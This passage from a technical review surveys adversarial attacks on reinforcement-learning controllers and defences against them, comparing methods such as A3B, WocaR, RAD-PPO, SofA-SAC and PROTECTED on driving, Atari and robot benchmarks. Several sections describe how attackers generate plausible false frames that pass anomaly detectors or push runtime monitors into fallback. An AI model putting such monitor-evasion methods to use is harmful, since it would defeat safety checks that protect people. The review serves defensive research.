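where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A3B also asks whether the attacker could have done better. If a much more disruptive reading was available in state s, then s is a less likely explanation for s_o. It makes b(s) proportional to exp(z(s)), with

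z(s) = D_KL(π(s_o) ‖ π(s)) / D_KL(π(ν(s)) ‖ π(s)),

where ν(s) is the most disruptive reading that a 50-step search can find. If the search succeeds, z lies between 0 and 1, so no sampled state can receive more than e, or about 2.7, times the probability of another. A3B therefore never comes close to ruling out a sampled state. A2B has no such limit and can put nearly all its belief in one state.

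The basic method uses no history, so its belief about the state does not narrow as evidence accumulates. The penalty is large only when nearby states lead the policy to different actions or make the chosen action less rewarding. The penalty therefore depends on criticality as well as uncertainty, though the method assumes every reading is equally imprecise.

The table compares A3B with CARRL, the certified worst-case rule of Everett and colleagues, on four simulated driving tasks and three Atari games. Each cell gives the nominal score and the lower of the scores under two attacks, one gradient-based and one that maximises the change in action.

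| Task | Ordinary | CARRL | WocaR | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 24.8 / 13.6 | 24.4 / 4.9 | 21.5 / 6.2 | 23.8 / 22.6 |
| Merging | 14.9 / 10.2 | 12.6 / 12.0 | 14.9 / 11.7 | 14.9 / 14.9 |
| Roundabout | 10.3 / 3.9 | 9.8 / 5.9 | 6.8 / 6.1 | 10.5 / 10.2 |
| Intersection | 9.3 / 3.6 | 8.0 / 7.5 | 10.0 / 3.3 | 10.0 / 9.7 |
| Pong | 21.0 / −20.0 | 13.0 / 6.0 | 21.0 / 18.7 | 21.0 / 20.8 |
| Freeway | 29.0 / 2.0 | 18.5 / 15.4 | 31.2 / 19.8 | 33.2 / 31.0 |
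| RoadRunner | 42,970 / 10,003 | 26,510 / 22,100 | 44,156 / 12,750 | 44,290 / 41,001 |

A3B had a higher attacked score than CARRL on all seven tasks and a higher nominal score on all but the highway task. On Freeway and RoadRunner, CARRL scored more than a third lower than the ordinary agent, while A3B scored no lower. This is the best evidence that a less pessimistic rule can improve both returns.

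The comparison with WocaR on Freeway may mix attacks of different strengths. WocaR's attacked score, 19.8, is the same as the one Liang and colleagues published for a different attack with a budget of only 3/255, while the budgets here were 0.1 and 0.15. On the highway, a second table in the same paper gives the ordinary agent 28.8 and A3B 25.8, a loss of 10% instead of 4%. Letting A3B remember the previous reading removed the loss in that table, raising its score to 28.8.

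On the MuJoCo robots, A3B's nominal return was 9% below ordinary PPO's on Hopper, 7% above it on Walker2d and within 5% of it on the other two. A3B beat WocaR-PPO on all four robots, both with and without an attack.

The belief may matter less than the theory suggests. On HalfCheetah, sampling two states worked as well as sampling twenty, although two random states can hardly represent everything an attacker might be hiding. Much of the benefit may come from a mild penalty on sensitivity to the observation. Strengthening that penalty by raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 cut the nominal return from 5,538 to 4,286 and the attacked return from 4,986 to 4,021.

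### Switching caution on while the robot runs

A controller can also keep its ordinary policy and intervene only when the current reading leaves room for danger. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, do this for an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera:

1. Given an image, GUARDIAN computes guaranteed limits on the position and heading that the vision network could have estimated from any image within ε. It widens these limits by the network's known error to get a set X of possible true states.
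2. It calculates the lowest value of V(f(s, u, d)) over every state s in X and every allowed disturbance d. Here f gives the next state under the planned command u, and V is negative if disturbances could then force the aircraft off the runway whatever it did.
3. If this minimum is zero or more, the planned command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, GUARDIAN substitutes the command with the highest minimum.

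GUARDIAN's override acts only in states that are both uncertain and critical, so an aircraft's position can be very uncertain in the middle of the runway without triggering it. In a simulation with an ε of 0.021, an attack on the vision network steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the protected aircraft stayed on it. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds.

The safety proof covers every perturbation within ε, including those from an attacker who knows about the override, but it assumes that one steering direction is safe for all possible states close to the edge. If the set X included both edges of the runway, steering away from one would mean steering towards the other. The perturbation must be small enough to rule this out, and GUARDIAN has to check this as it runs.

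*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026), by contrast, uses a filter that is always on. The filter gives a drone's policy the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with degraded satellite positioning, and the policy chooses its own response. Near mid-air collisions fell by 90%. But the filter relies on a fixed assumption about the positioning error, so it makes other drones appear closer even when the signal is perfect. With a moderate assumed error of 30 metres, each pair can appear up to 60 metres closer along each axis.

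Other systems use evidence that a sensor has been attacked. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that switching to a separate robust controller after detecting an attack can be overly conservative. Its method estimates the probability that each sensor is compromised and disables only the suspect ones. When the evidence is unclear, it makes a small test movement chosen so that compromised and uncompromised sensors would give different readings. *MDRC* (2026) restores corrupted readings for traffic-light controllers, but assumes that a separate anomaly detector will trigger the recovery. Its tests include attackers who can query the controller and choose the readings that most disrupt it, but do not check whether an attacker could fool the detector.

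### When the attacker targets the test for ambiguity

An attacker can switch off a selective method's caution when the robot needs it by making a dangerous state look unambiguous. The attacker can also make a safe state look ambiguous, so that the robot loses return through unnecessary caution.

Sun and Zheng's exact set M_t prevents the first attack if ε and the model of the environment are correct. The true state is in the set at the start, each update includes every state it could move to, and the new true state always lies within ε of the next reading. The attacker therefore cannot remove the true state from M_t. The attacker can only keep other states in the set, for example by repeatedly reporting 55 centimetres at a clear gap. This guarantee does not extend to 30 guesses from a recurrent network or four cleaned images, which may all miss the true state.

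*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a related limit for mobile phone networks, where a monitor replaces a learned controller with a verified fallback when the network nears an unsafe state. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones that an attacker may control. Suppose the attacker controls q measurement channels and there is no noise. A monitor that switches to the fallback only when the network leaves a predefined safe region can guarantee safety only if the remaining channels still determine the safety-relevant quantities when any 2q channels are removed.

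Four sensors measuring the same doorway illustrate the factor of two. If an attacker controls two of them, two may read 45 centimetres and two 55, and the readings don't show which pair is false. Adding a fifth sensor would resolve this, because the three that the attacker doesn't control would form a majority. With too few sensors, the attacker can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical readings, so any monitor must interrupt some safe operation or miss some danger, however good its detector is. Al-Eryani finds that the best response is to consider every state consistent with the readings, as Sun and Zheng's exact method does. Such a monitor never misses a danger, and it intervenes needlessly only when the attacker drives the system close to the boundary.

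The papers on learned policies differ in how directly they tested this problem. Liang et al. and Belaire et al. trained PA-AD attackers against the finished policies. This is a reasonable test because their methods use worst-case values, weights and beliefs only in training, so there is no separate ambiguity check for an attacker to fool. The attackers may still have been too weak. Belaire et al. trained theirs for 500 episodes per policy, and SAC adversaries have exposed weaknesses in a PPO policy that other learned attackers missed. When Belaire et al. raised the attack budget on HalfCheetah from 0.15 to 0.3, A3B's return fell from 4,986 to 3,896.

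Sun and Zheng's agents do form a belief while they run. Sun and Zheng tested the agents against PA-AD but left attacks designed to manipulate the belief as an open problem. They and their colleagues took up this problem in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker knows the policy and its defences. It uses a diffusion model to generate a plausible next frame, then adjusts the frame so that the agent chooses a bad action but an anomaly detector still accepts it.

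The attack cut DP-DQN's score from about 20 to −20.6 in Pong and from about 29 to 21.8 in Freeway, where 21.8 is roughly what an agent gets by always moving forward without looking. A second version, which invents a whole false sequence of events with each frame consistent with the last, lowered the Freeway score to 10.6. The false frames also scored as more normal on the anomaly detector than frames with a change of 1/255 per pixel, with an average error of about 1.0 compared with 3.5. A defence that became cautious only when an image looked abnormal would therefore have been less likely to react to the more harmful attack.

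The attacker also used Liang and colleagues' state weights. When it could alter only a quarter of the frames, it chose those with the largest w(s), where a wrong action would do the most damage. In Pong, DP-DQN's score still fell to −9.2 and WocaR-DQN's to −21. Both defences assume that the altered image stays within a small ε-ball of the true one, but this attacker's images are not confined to it. An agent can therefore correctly conclude that only one state lies within ε of its observation and still be wrong about the true state.

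An invented sequence of events fails if the agent gets even one trusted measurement of the true state before the harm is done. In Al-Eryani's example network, adding three counters that phones cannot influence raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. The counters do not stop an attacker from causing unnecessary caution, because a phone can create real congestion and report it truthfully. An attacker who can push the network to the switching point this way decides when the fallback takes over.

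## Can training weigh nominal and attacked performance together?

Training can aim for a chosen balance between nominal and attacked return instead of the best worst case. The simplest way is to maximise a weighted average. If an attacker is active in a share q of a policy's episodes, the policy's average return is

(1 − q) × nominal return + q × attacked return.

Setting q to 0 gives the ordinary training objective, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-case objective. Xu and Mannor's compromise between nominal and worst-case return has the same form, and the safety-domain loss for the lidar-guided robot is a similar weighted sum.

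### How common must attacks be?

In Li and colleagues' results for BankHeist, DQN scored 1,317 without an attack and 22 under attack, while SA-DQN with gradient search scored 1,249 and 966. SA-DQN's score is thus 68 points lower in an ordinary episode and 944 points higher in an attacked one, so its average is higher once q, the share of episodes that are attacked, exceeds 68/(68 + 944), or 6.7%. On Freeway, DQN scored 33.9 without an attack and zero under attack, while SA-DQN with convex relaxation scored 30.0 in both cases. SA-DQN has the higher average there once q exceeds 3.9/(3.9 + 30.0), or 11.5%.

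A break-even point also depends on which other policies are available. RADIAL-DQN scored 33.1 and 33.3 on Freeway, so it beats the convex SA-DQN at every q. Among all the Freeway agents in that comparison, DQN is best when q is below about 1%, SA-DQN with gradient search from there to about 5%, and RADIAL-DQN above that. The lower boundary is approximate because it depends on a nominal difference of 0.3 crossings.

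These figures hold only for the attack in the experiment. A stronger attack that hurts the robust policy raises the break-even point, because DQN's score on Freeway under attack is already zero and cannot fall further. Li and colleagues consider strong attacks relatively rare in practice, which would make q small, but an attacker who learns that a policy is fragile may attack it more often.

### When an average is the wrong measure

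Many small gains can outweigh one disaster in an average, which is misleading if the disaster also ends all later episodes. In the doorway example, if 1% of the paths are blocked, going fast averages 9.4 points per doorway and going slowly averages 5.96. But if a crash destroys an irreplaceable robot, then over 1,000 doorways the fast robot passes about 99 before it crashes and earns about 940 points in total, while the slow robot earns 5,960.

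A larger penalty for crashing can correct the average, but the best policy depends on the size of that penalty. In Wei and colleagues' left-turn experiment, the slower car lost about 1.4 seconds per 100 metres, and it failed 4% of its turns under the weaker attack, compared with 82% for PPO. If an attacker interferes with one turn in a million, each turn is 100 metres long and every failure is a crash, the slower car is better when a crash is worse than three weeks of delay. A designer who does not want to choose a penalty for crashing can instead cap the probability of a crash and maximise nominal return under that cap, much as safe reinforcement learning limits expected cost.

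### Minimising regret

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to use regret, the difference between the return obtained and the return the best alternative would have obtained in the same circumstances. The table shows regret for the doorway example, including the option of stopping for 3 points.

| Action | Path clear | Path blocked | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Clear minus blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
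| Fast | 10 | −50 | −50 | 53 | 60 |
| Slow | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stop | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The worst-case rule stops, while minimising the largest regret selects slow.

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, define regret differently, as a policy's own value without an attack minus its value under attack, which corresponds to the last column. Stopping is perfect by this measure, and would be even if it earned nothing. Minimising this regret alone can therefore make a robot more cautious than the worst-case rule does.

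Even this kind of regret is hard to minimise over a whole episode, because the calculation has to consider every possible adversary. It also lacks a property that Q-learning needs, namely that the best plan from now on contains the best plan from the next step on. Belaire and colleagues therefore minimise an approximation, cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER):

δ(z, a) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ E[ min over a′ of δ(z′, a′) ].

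Here z is the reading, N(z) is the set of states within ε of it, and z′ is the next reading. At every step, CCER adds the largest immediate reward that the action could lose if the reading were false, whether or not an attack occurs. A mistake that does harm only later adds nothing to CCER at the step where the agent makes it. Belaire and colleagues report a related weakness in games with sparse rewards, such as Pong, where the score of one of their agents, RAD-DRN, fell from 21 to 14 under attack.

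They recognise that minimising CCER can lower nominal return too far, so RAD-DRN combines it with ordinary value:

utility = V(z) − β δ(z).

The caution weight β is the tuning parameter. For a single decision, the utility is (1 − β) times the reward if the reading is correct plus β times the worst possible reward. This is the earlier weighted average with β in place of q. At an ambiguous doorway, going fast has the highest utility when β is below 1/14, going slowly when β is between 1/14 and 3/4, and stopping when β is above 3/4. But RAD-DRN's final network can choose only between the action with the highest value and the action with the lowest CCER. In this example those are going fast and stopping, so the robot could never choose the sensible compromise of going slowly.

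RAD-PPO builds CCER into PPO's policy updates and has no such restriction. RAD-CHT also trains a series of increasingly capable attackers and minimises CCER against a mixture of them. The table gives nominal return and the lower of the returns under two attacks.

| Method | Highway driving | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.8 / 13.6 | 2,741 / 36 | 5,566 / −27 | 3,635 / 680 | 1,350 / 0 |
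| RADIAL | 28.6 / 2.4 | 3,737 / 2,401 | 4,724 / 3,911 | 5,251 / 3,480 | 1,349 / 997 |
| WocaR | 21.5 / 6.2 | 3,136 / 1,510 | 3,993 / 3,475 | 4,594 / 3,928 | 1,220 / 1,154 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 / 20.0 | 3,473 / 2,783 | 4,426 / 4,022 | 4,743 / 3,922 | 1,340 / 1,301 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 / 21.1 | 3,506 / 2,910 | 4,230 / 3,934 | 4,790 / 4,009 | not tested |

RAD-CHT has higher nominal and attacked returns than WocaR in all four tasks where both were run. On the three walking robots, RADIAL has a higher nominal return but a lower attacked return than either regret-based method. RADIAL has the higher weighted average of the two returns until attacks affect about 31% of episodes on Hopper, 47% on Walker2d and 73% on HalfCheetah. The attacks on these robots were fairly weak, and none used a learned adversary.

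The regret-based agents seem to be robust in a different way, by limiting the harm when an attack changes their actions. In one highway test, an attacker attacked only at selected moments. It changed RADIAL's action in 5% of attempts, yet RADIAL's score fell from about 22 to 4.2. RAD-CHT, a regret-based agent, still scored 20.1 even though the attacker changed its action in 60% of attempts. It may have kept to situations where a wrong action did little harm, for example by leaving more space around other cars.

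### Making extreme perturbations costly

The usual perturbation budget treats every error up to ε as equally available to the attacker and every larger error as impossible. Real sensor noise usually has no such boundary, and large errors are simply rarer than small ones. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from an expected noise distribution p and penalise the adversary for departing from it. The adversary ν minimises

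E[ Q(s, ã) ] + α_attk · D(ν, p),

where ã is the action that the false observation causes, and D measures how far the adversary's choices differ from ordinary noise. The tuning parameter α_attk sets the size of the penalty. As it approaches zero, the adversary always picks the most harmful observation. When it is very large, the adversary adds only ordinary noise.

If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best attack reweights ordinary noise as VALT-SOFT's adversary does. Suppose noise has a 1% chance of making a blocked doorway look clear, which lowers the robot's payoff from 2 to −50. The adversary raises that chance to 12% when α_attk is 20, to 65% when it is 10 and to more than 99% when it is 5. Because α_attk is in units of return, the same setting can produce a much more severe attack in one task than in another.

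SofA-SAC trains a SAC agent against this adversary:

1. The agent acts in the simulator with accurate readings, and the algorithm stores its experience.
2. For each stored state, the algorithm draws 64 noisy observations from p and estimates the value of the action that each would cause.
3. The learning target replaces the ordinary value of the next state with −α_attk · log(mean of exp(−value/α_attk)), which lies between the average and the minimum of the 64 values.
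4. The policy update gives more weight to the noisy observations that do more harm.

A variant, EpsA-SAC, keeps the usual ε-ball and has the same kind of adversary as VALT-EPS. The adversary uses the worst observation with probability κ and a noisy one otherwise, so the target is κ times the worst value plus 1 − κ times the average value under noise. The weighting therefore applies at every step instead of across episodes, and the nominal part uses noisy readings instead of accurate ones. In training, κ rose from zero to 0.8 or 1.

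Nakanishi and colleagues compared both methods with SA-SAC, which adds Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty to SAC. They adjusted the penalty so that SA-SAC's nominal return roughly matched their own agents'. The table gives median nominal returns over 16 training runs and the lowest median under any of the attacks. The attacks include two kinds of learned adversary.

| Robot | Ordinary SAC | SA-SAC | EpsA-SAC |
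|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,111 / −1,140 | 7,769 / 1,065 | 7,682 / 4,279 |
| Hopper | 3,278 / 1,840 | 3,191 / 3,097 | 3,310 / 3,149 |
| Walker2d | 5,588 / 2,253 | 6,056 / 5,169 | 5,929 / 5,135 |
| Ant | 5,379 / −542 | 5,692 / 710 | 5,957 / 2,052 |

On HalfCheetah, EpsA-SAC kept four times as much return under attack as SA-SAC, with almost the same nominal return. But it had a higher average return than ordinary SAC only if attacks affected more than half of all episodes. The two robust methods were nearly equal on Hopper and Walker2d.

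SofA-SAC used α_attk = 4 during training on every robot. The next table gives its nominal return, its return against an attacker with the same setting, and its return against an attacker that always picks the worst of 64 noisy observations.

| Robot | SA-SAC | SofA-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,769 / 3,321 / 1,804 | 7,721 / 6,026 / 2,660 |
| Hopper | 3,334 / 2,626 / 1,416 | 3,294 / 3,160 / 568 |
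| Walker2d | 5,416 / 4,753 / 1,150 | 5,745 / 5,005 / 811 |
| Ant | 6,947 / 2,637 / 935 | 6,817 / 3,940 / 1,339 |

SofA-SAC performed better on all four robots against the attacker it was trained to resist, but on Hopper and Walker2d it performed worse than SA-SAC against the harsher attacker. A soft constraint gives up some protection against extreme errors, so it suits a designer who has good reason to think such errors are rare.

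The researchers also tried WocaR's worst-case values with SAC. As the attack budget grew during training, the estimated values dropped too low and performance suddenly collapsed on all four robots. An agent that learns from such pessimistic estimates can lose return that it would have kept even under attack.

### Leaving part of the reward within reach

Schott and colleagues prevent that kind of collapse by limiting how much damage the training adversary can do. For each state and action, let Q_nom be the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable return against the strongest attack. Their condition for a reward-preserving attack is that some policy adapted to it can still earn at least

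Q_worst + α (Q_nom − Q_worst).

The tuning parameter α sets how much of the gap between the normal value and the value under the strongest attack must remain achievable. If crossing the narrow bridge is worth 100 points normally and 0 under the strongest attack, an α of 0.6 means 60 points must remain achievable. The adversary must therefore use weaker perturbations on the bridge than in open country.

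The limit also determines how cautious the agent becomes. If the attacks do as much damage as the condition allows, the agent prefers a safer action when its gain in worst-case return is more than α/(1 − α) times its loss of nominal return. With α at 0.6, the action must gain more than 1.5 worst-case points for each nominal point lost. The doorway robot gains 52 worst-case points and loses 4 nominal points by going slowly, so it would go slowly for any α below 13/14. In the weighted average, going slowly is better when q exceeds 1/14, so 1 − α has the same role as q.

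If the attack budget is so large that the strongest attack reduces every state and action to the same minimum return, no action is safer than another. An agent trained to weigh both nominal and attacked performance then keeps its nominal preferences, whereas a worst-case planner might give up on the task.

Calculating the best policy for every attack is impractical for a neural network, so Schott and colleagues use a critic that estimates the agent's return at different attack strengths. At each step, the algorithm tests 40 strengths and finds the largest whose estimated return stays above the limit. It then draws the actual strength at random, staying below that maximum 99% of the time. The estimates come from a slightly older copy of the agent, so the limit is only approximate.

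Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with three training runs per setting, starting from a SAC agent that had already learned to run. They reported returns only as curves, without exact values. An α of 0.6 worked best, and values from 0.3 to 0.7 gave strong results over the whole range of attack strengths. In the main comparison, the agent trained with α = 0.6 had higher returns than agents trained with uniformly random attack strengths, both without attacks and at every attack strength tested. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. With other kinds of attack, some of them were slightly better than the α = 0.6 agent at particular strengths. The tests did not include learned adversaries or other robust methods such as SA-SAC.

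### Losing control of some actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, use a simpler mixture. With probability α at each step, an adversary chooses the action instead of the agent, as if someone had suddenly pushed the robot. Training looks for the policy π that maximises the return when the adversary π̄ chooses its actions as harmfully as possible:

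max over π, min over π̄, of the expected return from (1 − α)π + απ̄.

This attack changes actions, not observations, so it creates no ambiguous states. The probability α applies to each step rather than each episode, so at α = 0.1, the value used in the main tests, the adversary acts at least once in almost every 100-step episode.

In a second version, the adversary blends its action ā with the agent's action a, so the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αā. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight. The best policy may then need to be random. Suppose the reward is the square of an action between −1 and 1, and α is 0.1. An agent that always chooses 1 can guarantee only 0.64, because the adversary can always choose −1. Choosing 1 or −1 by coin toss guarantees an average of 0.81.

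Tessler and colleagues trained both versions with DDPG and compared them with ordinary DDPG on several MuJoCo tasks. In most tasks, both versions scored higher than the ordinary agent even without disturbances. The exception they highlight is InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task where the takeover version scored lower. They suggest that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task, or that settings chosen on Hopper did not suit InvertedPendulum.

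Robust training helped DDPG learn, much as the smoothness penalty did on Walker2d, though the robust objective cannot raise the highest possible nominal return. Part of the benefit came from exploration, since on Hopper the takeover version beat ordinary DDPG even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds to try new actions. When the agent collected its experience without the adversary's interference, the takeover version lost its advantage, while the blended version kept most of its own.

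### Moving the frontier, or moving along it

For a given task and set of allowed attacks, some pairs of nominal and attacked return cannot be achieved by any policy. The best achievable pairs form a frontier that does not depend on the training method. Each method also has its own frontier, made up of the best pairs it can reach as its tuning parameter varies, and a better method has a frontier closer to the true one. Changing q, β, κ or either α may only select another point on the method's existing frontier.

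Comparing one agent from each method often cannot distinguish these possibilities. On Hopper, RADIAL and RAD-CHT could be points on one curve, since one has the higher nominal return and the other has the higher attacked return. A combined score doesn't help either. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) proposed Robust-AUC, the average return over a range of changes to a robot's physical properties. A policy whose return falls steadily from 100 to zero over that range scores 50, the same as one that earns 50 throughout.

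Researchers can run a more informative experiment by training every method at many settings of its tuning parameter, with equal training time and several runs per setting. They then train new attackers against each finished policy and plot its attacked return against its nominal return. If one method has a higher attacked return than the others at the same nominal return, by more than the variation between runs, it has improved the trade-off in that region.

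The plot should also include a straight line between an ordinary policy and a robust one. A designer can reach any point on that line by choosing between the two policies at random before each episode, so a new method is an improvement only if it lies above the line. SA-SAC falls below it on HalfCheetah. Using EpsA-SAC in 98% of episodes and ordinary SAC in the rest would match SA-SAC's nominal return of 7,769 and earn about 4,190 under attack, compared with SA-SAC's 1,065.

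Nakanishi and colleagues came closest to this experiment by matching nominal returns and varying both methods' tuning parameters. Their results show a clear shift in the frontier on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Walker2d. A trade-off remained on HalfCheetah even with the better method. Raising α_attk to 2,048, which makes the training adversary almost the same as ordinary noise, increased SofA-SAC's nominal return but reduced its protection against stronger attacks.

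## Can a controller adjust its caution while it operates?

The best balance between nominal and attacked return depends on how often attacks happen, which a designer rarely knows before a robot goes into use. A controller could instead adjust its behaviour as evidence of an attack arrives. It can adjust between episodes, using the reward it has earned, or within an episode, using its earlier readings or an alarm from an attack detector. Each approach can preserve nominal return, but learning from reward takes many episodes, and false alarms make a robot unnecessarily cautious.

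### Choosing among several trained policies

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces PROTECTED, a method that trains a small set of policies and learns which one to run while it operates. The set should exclude any dominated policy, meaning one that a random mixture of the others matches or beats against every attacker. Suppose policy A earns 100 without an attack and 20 under one, and policy B earns 60 either way. Choosing between them by coin toss averages 80 without an attack and 40 under one, so a third policy that earns 75 and 35 is dominated.

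Training builds the set one policy at a time:

1. The first policy aims for the highest return under the most favourable attacker. In theory this is an attacker who changes nothing, so the first policy is an ordinary one.
2. The algorithm copies the latest policy and pairs the copy with a new attacker.
3. It estimates how each finished policy performs against this attacker and picks the best one.
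4. It updates the attacker to widen the new policy's lead over that best finished policy.
5. It updates the new policy with PPO to raise its return against the attacker, then goes back to the third step.
6. After a fixed number of updates, the new policy joins the set and the search for the next one begins.

The attacker here looks for conditions that the existing policies handle badly and a new policy could handle better, whereas ATLA's adversary only tries to lower the agent's reward.

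While the robot operates, a bandit algorithm called EXP3 chooses among the policies. A bandit algorithm learns which of several options gives the highest reward, using only the rewards of the options it picks.

1. All policies start with equal weight.
2. The algorithm draws one policy at random according to the weights and runs it for a whole episode.
3. It divides the episode's reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, and adds the result to the policy's running score. The division makes up for policies that the algorithm rarely draws.
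4. It sets each weight in proportion to exp(η × score), where η controls how fast the weights move.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Regret here is the return that the best single policy would have earned over the same episodes, minus the return the robot actually earned. After T episodes, the expected regret per episode is at most

2H √(K log K / T) + δ.

H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so H is also the highest possible return. K is the number of policies in the set. The first term is the return lost while finding out which policy works, and it shrinks as T grows. The second term, δ, is the largest advantage that a policy outside the set could have over the best policy inside it, across all attackers. A larger set can lower δ, but it takes longer to search.

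With five policies, the first term is 20% of the highest possible return after 800 episodes and 5% after 12,800. With fewer than 33 episodes, the term exceeds H, so the bound imposes no limit.

The bound holds even if the attacker changes from one episode to the next, but it compares the robot with one fixed policy, not with the right policy for each phase. The running scores also include every episode since the first, which slows the response to a new attack. Suppose a fast policy scores 10 in each quiet episode and 0 in each attacked one, while a cautious policy scores 6 and 5. After 500 quiet episodes, the fast policy leads by about 2,000 points, and the cautious one needs about 400 attacked episodes to catch up.

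Liu and colleagues tested PROTECTED on the four-legged Ant with attacks that switched on and off, either at intervals of 100 to 1,000 episodes or at random. PROTECTED's weights changed with the attacks, and its average return stayed above that of two fixed robust policies.

### Results with five policies

The table compares PROTECTED with WocaR-PPO, usually the strongest of the earlier methods in these tests. Each cell gives the nominal return, the return under an ATLA-style learned adversary (SA-RL), and the return under PA-AD, which the researchers treat as the strongest attack. The figures for ordinary PPO come from the ATLA experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which used the same perturbation budgets.

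| Robot | PPO, nominal only | WocaR-PPO | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,616 / 2,390 / 2,579 | 3,652 / 2,526 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,156 / 3,770 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 6,085 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 6,032 / 5,365 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 5,089 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,596 / 3,822 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,524 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED matched or beat ordinary PPO's nominal return on all four robots and beat WocaR-PPO in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was the SA-RL attack on HalfCheetah, where PROTECTED scored 5% lower. The gains on Hopper are small compared with the variation between episodes. On HalfCheetah, PROTECTED's nominal return of 7,095 is far below ordinary SAC's.

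The Walker2d result is the most striking but also the least certain, because another table in the paper gives PROTECTED's return under PA-AD as 4,239 instead of 5,803. That table also lists 4,239 as the score of WocaR-PPO's best run, so it may be a copying error. Either figure is well above WocaR-PPO's 2,722.

Most of the improvement comes from the policies, not the bandit. When Liu and colleagues ran the same bandit over three older robust policies, it scored 4,193 on Walker2d without an attack and 3,158 under PA-AD. The new policies also had more training. Each one after the first starts from the previous policy and trains for half as long as the first did, so the fifth has had three times as much training in total as the first.

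The researchers attribute the better protection to a weakness in earlier methods, which often get stuck on mediocre policies. The best of 21 WocaR-PPO runs scored 3,284 under PA-AD on Hopper, above PROTECTED's best of 3,057, although WocaR-PPO's median run scored lower. Searching for policies that behave differently from those already found seems to make good results more reliable, which suggests that part of the loss in earlier work came from training.

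### Where the approach must fail

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every attacker within a reasonable number of episodes if regret is measured against all possible policies. Their example works like a combination lock. At each step one of two actions is right, and a single wrong action forfeits the reward at the end. The attacker always reports the same meaningless state, so the agent can only try combinations, and 20 steps allow more than a million of them. The researchers point out that this attacker makes very different states look alike, so the result may not apply to small perturbations in a system whose dynamics and rewards change smoothly. This exception does not cover a robot close to a collision, because its dynamics and rewards do not change smoothly.

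A second theorem shows that the set may have to grow exponentially with the length of the episode to avoid any shortfall. In its example, the true state at each step is one of two, each requiring a different action, and the attacker reports either the true state or the other one. Over H steps the attacker can follow 2^H patterns, each with its own best policy, so any set of fewer than 2^H policies falls short against at least one pattern. The proven shortfall is only a quarter of a point in an episode worth up to H points, so a small set could still be nearly as good. In the MuJoCo tests, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods, and seven did better than five. Training took about twice as long as it did for the earlier methods.

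### A vehicle may face only one attack

In the MuJoCo tests, the bandit found the best policy within 800 episodes. An Ant episode lasts up to 50 seconds at the simulator's standard settings, so 800 episodes would take up to about 11 hours of walking under attack. A delivery robot that meets the same jammer every day might gather that much experience, but a car that meets a spoofed obstacle once cannot. After months of driving without an attack, the car's bandit weights would favour the policy with the highest nominal return, which may be the least protected.

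The method also needs the true reward after each episode. A simulator supplies it, but a real vehicle has to calculate it from sensor measurements of how far it travelled and how close it came to other cars, and the attacker may control those sensors.

An older method, from *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018), reacts within an episode. It trains one policy for normal conditions and another for attacks, and a master agent chooses between them as often as every step. The master agent compares the reward received with the reward predicted by each policy's value estimates, and a shortfall suggests that the readings are false.

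They tested the idea on a pole-balancing task with long spells of random sensor errors. When the master was given the timing of the attacks, the normal policy kept 99% of its nominal return, compared with 47% for a single PPO policy trained through the same spells. A master without that information also learned to switch at nearly the right times. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must receive a bad reward before it can detect an attack, which is too late if the first bad reward comes from a crash.

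Some newer defences do not adapt during operation. The VALT methods in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) and the Q-learning method of Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) both settle the policy during training.

### Remembering earlier readings

A policy with memory can adjust its response with each new reading, without a reward signal. Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with eight memory states for the small grid maze where an attacker kept steering the agent into a trap. It earned close to the maximum reward against the same attacker.

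Memory also reduced the nominal loss in the ATLA experiments. Without memory, the ATLA policies scored between 14% and 30% below ordinary PPO when not under attack. With a recurrent network, the loss shrank from 30% to 12% on Walker2d, from 24% to 19% on HalfCheetah and from 14% to 1% on Ant, and on Hopper it became a gain of 10%. Return under attack also rose on all four robots. But a recurrent policy trained without an adversary still collapsed under attack, to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah, so memory helps only when the policy has been trained against an adversary.

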